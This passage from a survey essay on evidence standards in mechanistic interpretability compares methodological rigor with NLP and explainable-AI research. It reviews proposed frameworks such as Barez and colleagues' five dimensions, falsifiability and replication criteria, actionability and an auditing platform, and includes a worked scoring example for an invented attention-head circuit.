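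The ACL 2025 results don't show a clear advantage either. Papers there claimed to test faithfulness at almost the same rate as papers at the machine-learning conferences. ACL papers included user studies more often, but the published percentages appear to be based on only 56 papers, so 20% would be 11 papers. More than a quarter of the ACL papers were mainly mechanistic, so by then the conference no longer represented a separate community.

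In 2024, *From Insights to Actions* surveyed 138 people in NLP, most of whom did not work on interpretability. Based on their answers, it listed standardised, robust methods among the main things that NLP interpretability research still lacked.

NLP interpretability therefore did better than XAI at large in one important area. Its probing researchers developed several good controls within a few years, and comparison with random representations was fairly common. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many researchers who studied individual neurons also confirmed their findings with interventions. MI researchers could borrow better methods from this literature than from most research on saliency, but NLP had no settled procedure that everyone followed.

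### The reply "you did it too"

An MI researcher could fairly cite these figures against the claim that the MI community was uniquely careless. Selected examples, missing baselines and untested faithfulness were all common in the fields the criticism came from, and untested faithfulness still is.

A criticism of a particular experiment holds even if NLP and explainable-AI research had the same flaw. The study of contrast-consistent search by Burns and colleagues lacked a random-probe baseline, which weakened its evidence no matter how many NLP researchers had also omitted one.

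The reply also treats the researchers in each field as interchangeable. Belinkov, who had helped develop controls for probes, complained in 2023 that a safety paper had ignored better baselines. The 32 NLP papers without a formal evaluation do not rebut his complaint. At most, they show that he could have made the same complaint about many of his colleagues.

Many of the older papers appeared before anyone had published the relevant check, whereas most MI research on language models came after 2020, when checks for probes and saliency maps were already available. Omitting a check is therefore harder to excuse in 2023 than in 2017, but that is equally true for everyone publishing in 2023, including the XAI researchers in the ICML survey who did not claim to have tested faithfulness.

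If the reply is correct, MI researchers also have a reason to be more careful about the methods they borrow. Gradient-based scores were popular in XAI for years, but the reviews show that a method's popularity is poor evidence that it has passed a demanding test.

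## Proposed standards of evidence and how far they are followed

In explainable AI, researchers have published good checks years before most of their colleagues used them. In 2025 and 2026, people from that field and from mechanistic interpretability began to list the checks an interpretability paper should include.

### Five dimensions

Barez and colleagues made the most detailed proposal, in November 2026. They complain that researchers measure different methods in incompatible ways, and they want to judge all methods on the same five dimensions:

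| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between scores and effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of prompts on which removing them has a clear effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Overlap between circuits found with different random seeds |
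| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | The three scores below |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model |

Researchers would first state the model, the behaviour and what counts as success. They would then choose baselines, such as random directions or single neurons, and report all five dimensions along with the method's failures. These steps would answer much of the criticism about selected examples and missing comparisons.

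Sufficiency here is closest to what Wang and colleagues called faithfulness. None of the new measures includes their completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model, although that test exposed the Mary circuit's worst failure.

### Scoring an invented circuit

Let $M$ be the average of some measure of success, such as the logit difference, over many prompts. For a set of components $S$,

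$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without }S}}{M_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only }S}}{M_{\text{full}}}.$$

Researchers remove components by knocking them out. Specificity compares the effect of removing $S$ on the target behaviour $B$ with its effects on all the behaviours tested:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'}|s(S,B')|}, \qquad s(S,B) = M_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{without }S}.$$

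The sum covers $B$ itself and some control behaviours that the researcher chooses.

Suppose a researcher claims that a model uses ten attention heads to complete sentences like the Mary one. The full model's average logit difference is 4.0. It falls to 1.0 without the ten heads, and to 3.2 when only those heads are left. Removing the ten heads also lowers the score by 0.5 on a choice between "he" and "she", and by 1.5 on a test of closing quotation marks.

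Barez and colleagues ask for a comparison with an equal number of random components, so the researcher repeats every test with 100 random sets of ten heads. On average, the model scores 3.6 when a random set is removed and 0.2 when only a random set is kept. Removing a random set lowers the control scores by 0.3 and 0.5.

| | Circuit | Random sets, from average effects |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 1 − 1.0/4.0 = 0.75 | 1 − 3.6/4.0 = 0.10 |
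| Sufficiency | 3.2/4.0 = 0.80 | 0.2/4.0 = 0.05 |
| Specificity | 3.0/(3.0 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 0.60 | 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.33 |

The random sets show that losing ten heads doesn't always break the model. If they had scored 0.70 for necessity, the circuit's 0.75 would have meant little. They also help interpret the specificity score, because its baseline depends on the number of control behaviours. Heads that affect every behaviour equally score 0.33 with two controls and would score 0.10 with nine. A researcher could also raise the score by choosing controls that have nothing to do with names.

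Randomly chosen attention heads are still an easy baseline to beat, because a few heads often account for most of an effect, as Vig and colleagues found for gender bias. Ten heads chosen by a quick attribution score would be harder to beat.

### What the scores can hide

Necessity makes sense only if a task score of zero means that the ability is gone. A model that guesses between two names is right half the time, so removing a circuit responsible for the whole ability would lower accuracy from 100% to 50%, giving a necessity of only 0.5. The MIB benchmark avoids this problem by subtracting the score that remains when researchers replace every component.

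A circuit can also approximate the full model well on average but badly on individual prompts. Suppose the model scores 4.0 on every prompt, while the circuit alone scores 6.4 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The circuit's sufficiency is still 0.80, although it doesn't match the model on any prompt. In 2024, Joseph Miller and colleagues found this problem in real circuits.

Redundant parts make necessity scores misleading. The Name Mover Heads contribute much of the intact model's performance, but their necessity score would be only 0.05 because of the backup heads. In the network that computes "A or B", a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both score 1 for sufficiency and 0 for necessity, so the scores don't distinguish between them. Barez and colleagues leave open whether researchers should accept several explanations of one behaviour.

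The stability scores depend on what researchers compare. One score is the gap between the best and worst results across settings, divided by the average result. For the two date circuits that Méloux and colleagues found, with error rates of 19% and 20%, this score is about 0.05. That looks very stable, but the circuits hardly overlapped, which comparing the circuits themselves would reveal.

Another score measures whether the effect $s$ of removing a circuit survives paraphrasing:

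$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{E}(s^2)}.$$

If the effect is 6 on one wording and 0 on another, the score is $1 - 9/18 = 0.5$. A middling score can therefore mean that the circuit has no effect on half the wordings.

These tests take a lot of computation and time. With 200 prompts, the random comparison above takes $100 \times 2 \times 200 = 40{,}000$ runs for the names task alone. Those runs are quick in GPT-2 small but not in a very large model, and researchers would also have to repeat the search for the circuit with each seed and setting. Studies with human participants take even longer. Barez and colleagues concede that the full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies, and that any pass mark will be somewhat arbitrary.

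### Claims that an experiment could refute

Lee and colleagues set a standard for claims instead of scores. They want a claim to be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could refute it. It should also be reproducible, so that it holds across runs and on new data, and predictive, so that it tells researchers what the model will do in cases they haven't tried. They rated four families of methods:

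| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts chosen by people, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then use those concepts to produce an answer. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the diagnosis changes. Sparse autoencoders did badly on reproducibility partly because their features depend on the data. In one case, researchers found a refusal feature in chat text that did not carry over to web text.

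No method in the table meets all three criteria, but Lee and colleagues don't explain how they chose the ratings. They also left out activation patching and circuits, so the table is weak evidence about MI as a whole. The rating for attention is odd, because Jain and Wallace tested the claim that attention weights explain predictions and found strong evidence against it, which shows that the claim is falsifiable. The rating makes more sense as a criticism of papers that present attention heatmaps without making a clear claim.

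The example of a biased translation is more convincing. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Researchers find a neuron that causes this, but it could represent doctors or men. If all the doctors in their data are men and all the men are doctors, every result fits both readings. Testing sentences about female doctors and male nurses would help distinguish the two. This is an easy way to reduce the identification problem, though it works only for rival explanations that somebody has thought of.

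A much stricter test is to rebuild part of a network from its explanation. Nick Cammarata and colleagues did this in 2020 by replacing parts of an image network's curve detectors with simple handmade versions. Few explanations of language models are precise enough for this test.

### Repeating a finding on other models

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Stella Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to repeat their findings with other random seeds, model sizes and points in training. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues found that high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across training and model sizes, but the components involved changed considerably. A claim that a specific neuron detects indirect objects may therefore be true of one model but provide little evidence about language models in general.

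Studying training can also explain a puzzling result. In 2023, Ranadive and colleagues investigated why Leavitt and Morcos's networks could do well with few selective neurons. They traced selective neurons to early training and concluded that these neurons were a leftover from it. In another study, researchers changed when a model developed internal representations of syntax and confirmed that this development caused a later jump in its grammatical ability. Finding the representations in the finished model would have been much weaker evidence that they mattered.

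This standard addresses the charge that the field generalises from convenient examples. Meeting it requires someone to pay to train several models or to release copies saved during training, and outsiders rarely have either for the most capable systems. It also suits some purposes better than others. An auditor who wants to know whether one deployed model is lying doesn't need the same mechanism to exist in other models. Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining a single model's answers has practical value, but consider its scientific value limited.

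### Usefulness as a standard

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call research actionable if it informs a decision outside interpretability that nobody would otherwise have made. They grade it by how precisely it describes the action it enables and how well the researchers have tested that action. They also object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve", and want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning.

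The hardest version of this test would require a method to beat good alternatives on a real task that wasn't chosen to suit it. That would answer the complaint about baselines, but a method can pass even if the explanation for why it works is wrong. Orgad and colleagues argue that practical success is evidence that a finding reflects the real model, and they list ROME's fact editing among the well-validated examples. But Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This case shows the need for the separate tests of faithfulness and specificity that Orgad and colleagues also ask for.

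Exploratory research would suffer most if reviewers applied the standard strictly. The circuit for the Mary sentence led to no particular action, though Orgad and colleagues credit it with laying the groundwork for later circuit research. David Bau argued in 2025 for research driven by curiosity, because nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues don't dispute this, but they want the field to keep track of usefulness without demanding it of every paper.

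### Continuous review

Later readers can easily miss criticism that never reaches a published paper, such as the forum comments on causal scrubbing and Geiger's work. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results, corrections and objections at any time. The community would turn practices that proved useful into guidelines. Software would record which assumptions each claim depends on and flag the claim if someone refuted one of them.

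Their main example involves small networks trained on group operations, a class of mathematical operations that includes clock arithmetic. Two teams published conflicting explanations of these networks in peer-reviewed papers, one in 2023 and the other in 2024. In 2025, a third team found that each explanation was partly correct, and that the two could not be compared because the teams had used different experimental methods.

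This is good evidence for shared methods but weaker evidence for a new platform, since researchers resolved the conflict through ordinary papers within about two years. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet gathered users. Checking other people's work takes time and earns little prestige, so they suggest letting researchers build public portfolios of their reviews. They also want to keep the guidelines minimal, partly because passing a checklist can make a study look more rigorous than it is.

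In 2001, biology researchers agreed on the minimum information to report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. A similar agreement in MI could make "patching" results easier to compare. The platform could also make earlier work and failed experiments easier to find, which would help with the complaints about credit and selection, but errors that nobody had a reason to look for would still go unnoticed.

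### Signs of adoption

Members of the two communities now write standards together. Michael Saxon, who complained in 2023 that people studying language models ignored ACL research, co-wrote the paper by Lee and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who wrote the history of the split, worked on the paper about actionability. Yanai Elazar, who led the amnesic probing study, helped write the five-dimension framework, as did a researcher at Anthropic. But the agreement is less broad than five proposals might suggest, because Fazl Barez co-wrote all five and Saphra co-wrote three.

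Conferences have given these ideas some attention. Biderman and colleagues had a speaking slot in ICML's *Oral 1E Understanding* session in July 2026. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) invited short papers that reproduce established results. It encouraged random baselines, effect sizes and tests on other datasets and models, citing the results on untrained networks. These recommendations applied only to one special track.

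Reviewers sometimes apply a standard without a formal rule. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. The workshop presumably attracted people who already cared about usefulness, so the figure may not apply elsewhere. It also doesn't show that the other submissions met the standard. Orgad and colleagues say that publication standards in the field don't require researchers to demonstrate an application.

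Shared tasks can enforce a common measure because every team must submit results to the same scoring. The 2025 task built on MIB did this for circuits and for methods of locating variables. BlackboxNLP (2025) accepted only three papers from the shared task, alongside 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts. According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* page, teams had about eleven weeks between the call and the results deadline, which may have discouraged some.

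According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, methods with non-linear steps scored substantially higher at locating variables. But such a flexible method may do part of the computation itself, so a higher score on a common measure still doesn't establish that it found the variable in the model.

Some laboratories have reported unfavorable results for their own methods. Anthropic published the low success rate of its attribution graphs, and Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. These are selected examples, so they don't show what laboratories usually report.

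AI agents could also let researchers run far more replications, if the agents can do the work reliably. *Mechanist* (2026) gave agents the central claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and had them design and run experiments. The evaluation checks whether the agents used enough data, kept training and test data separate, ran interventions when a claim was causal, and drew conclusions that matched their numbers. However, an agent that knows the expected result may look for confirmation, or may remember the original paper from its training data. Including some false claims would test whether agents can reject them.

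No one seems to have counted how many MI papers include matched random controls, results from several seeds or a failure rate. The survey of 617 explainability papers comes closest, but it has no separate figure for faithfulness tests in mechanistic papers. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed missing baselines, selectively chosen examples and poor reporting of reproducibility among the field's problems, though they didn't measure how common these were.
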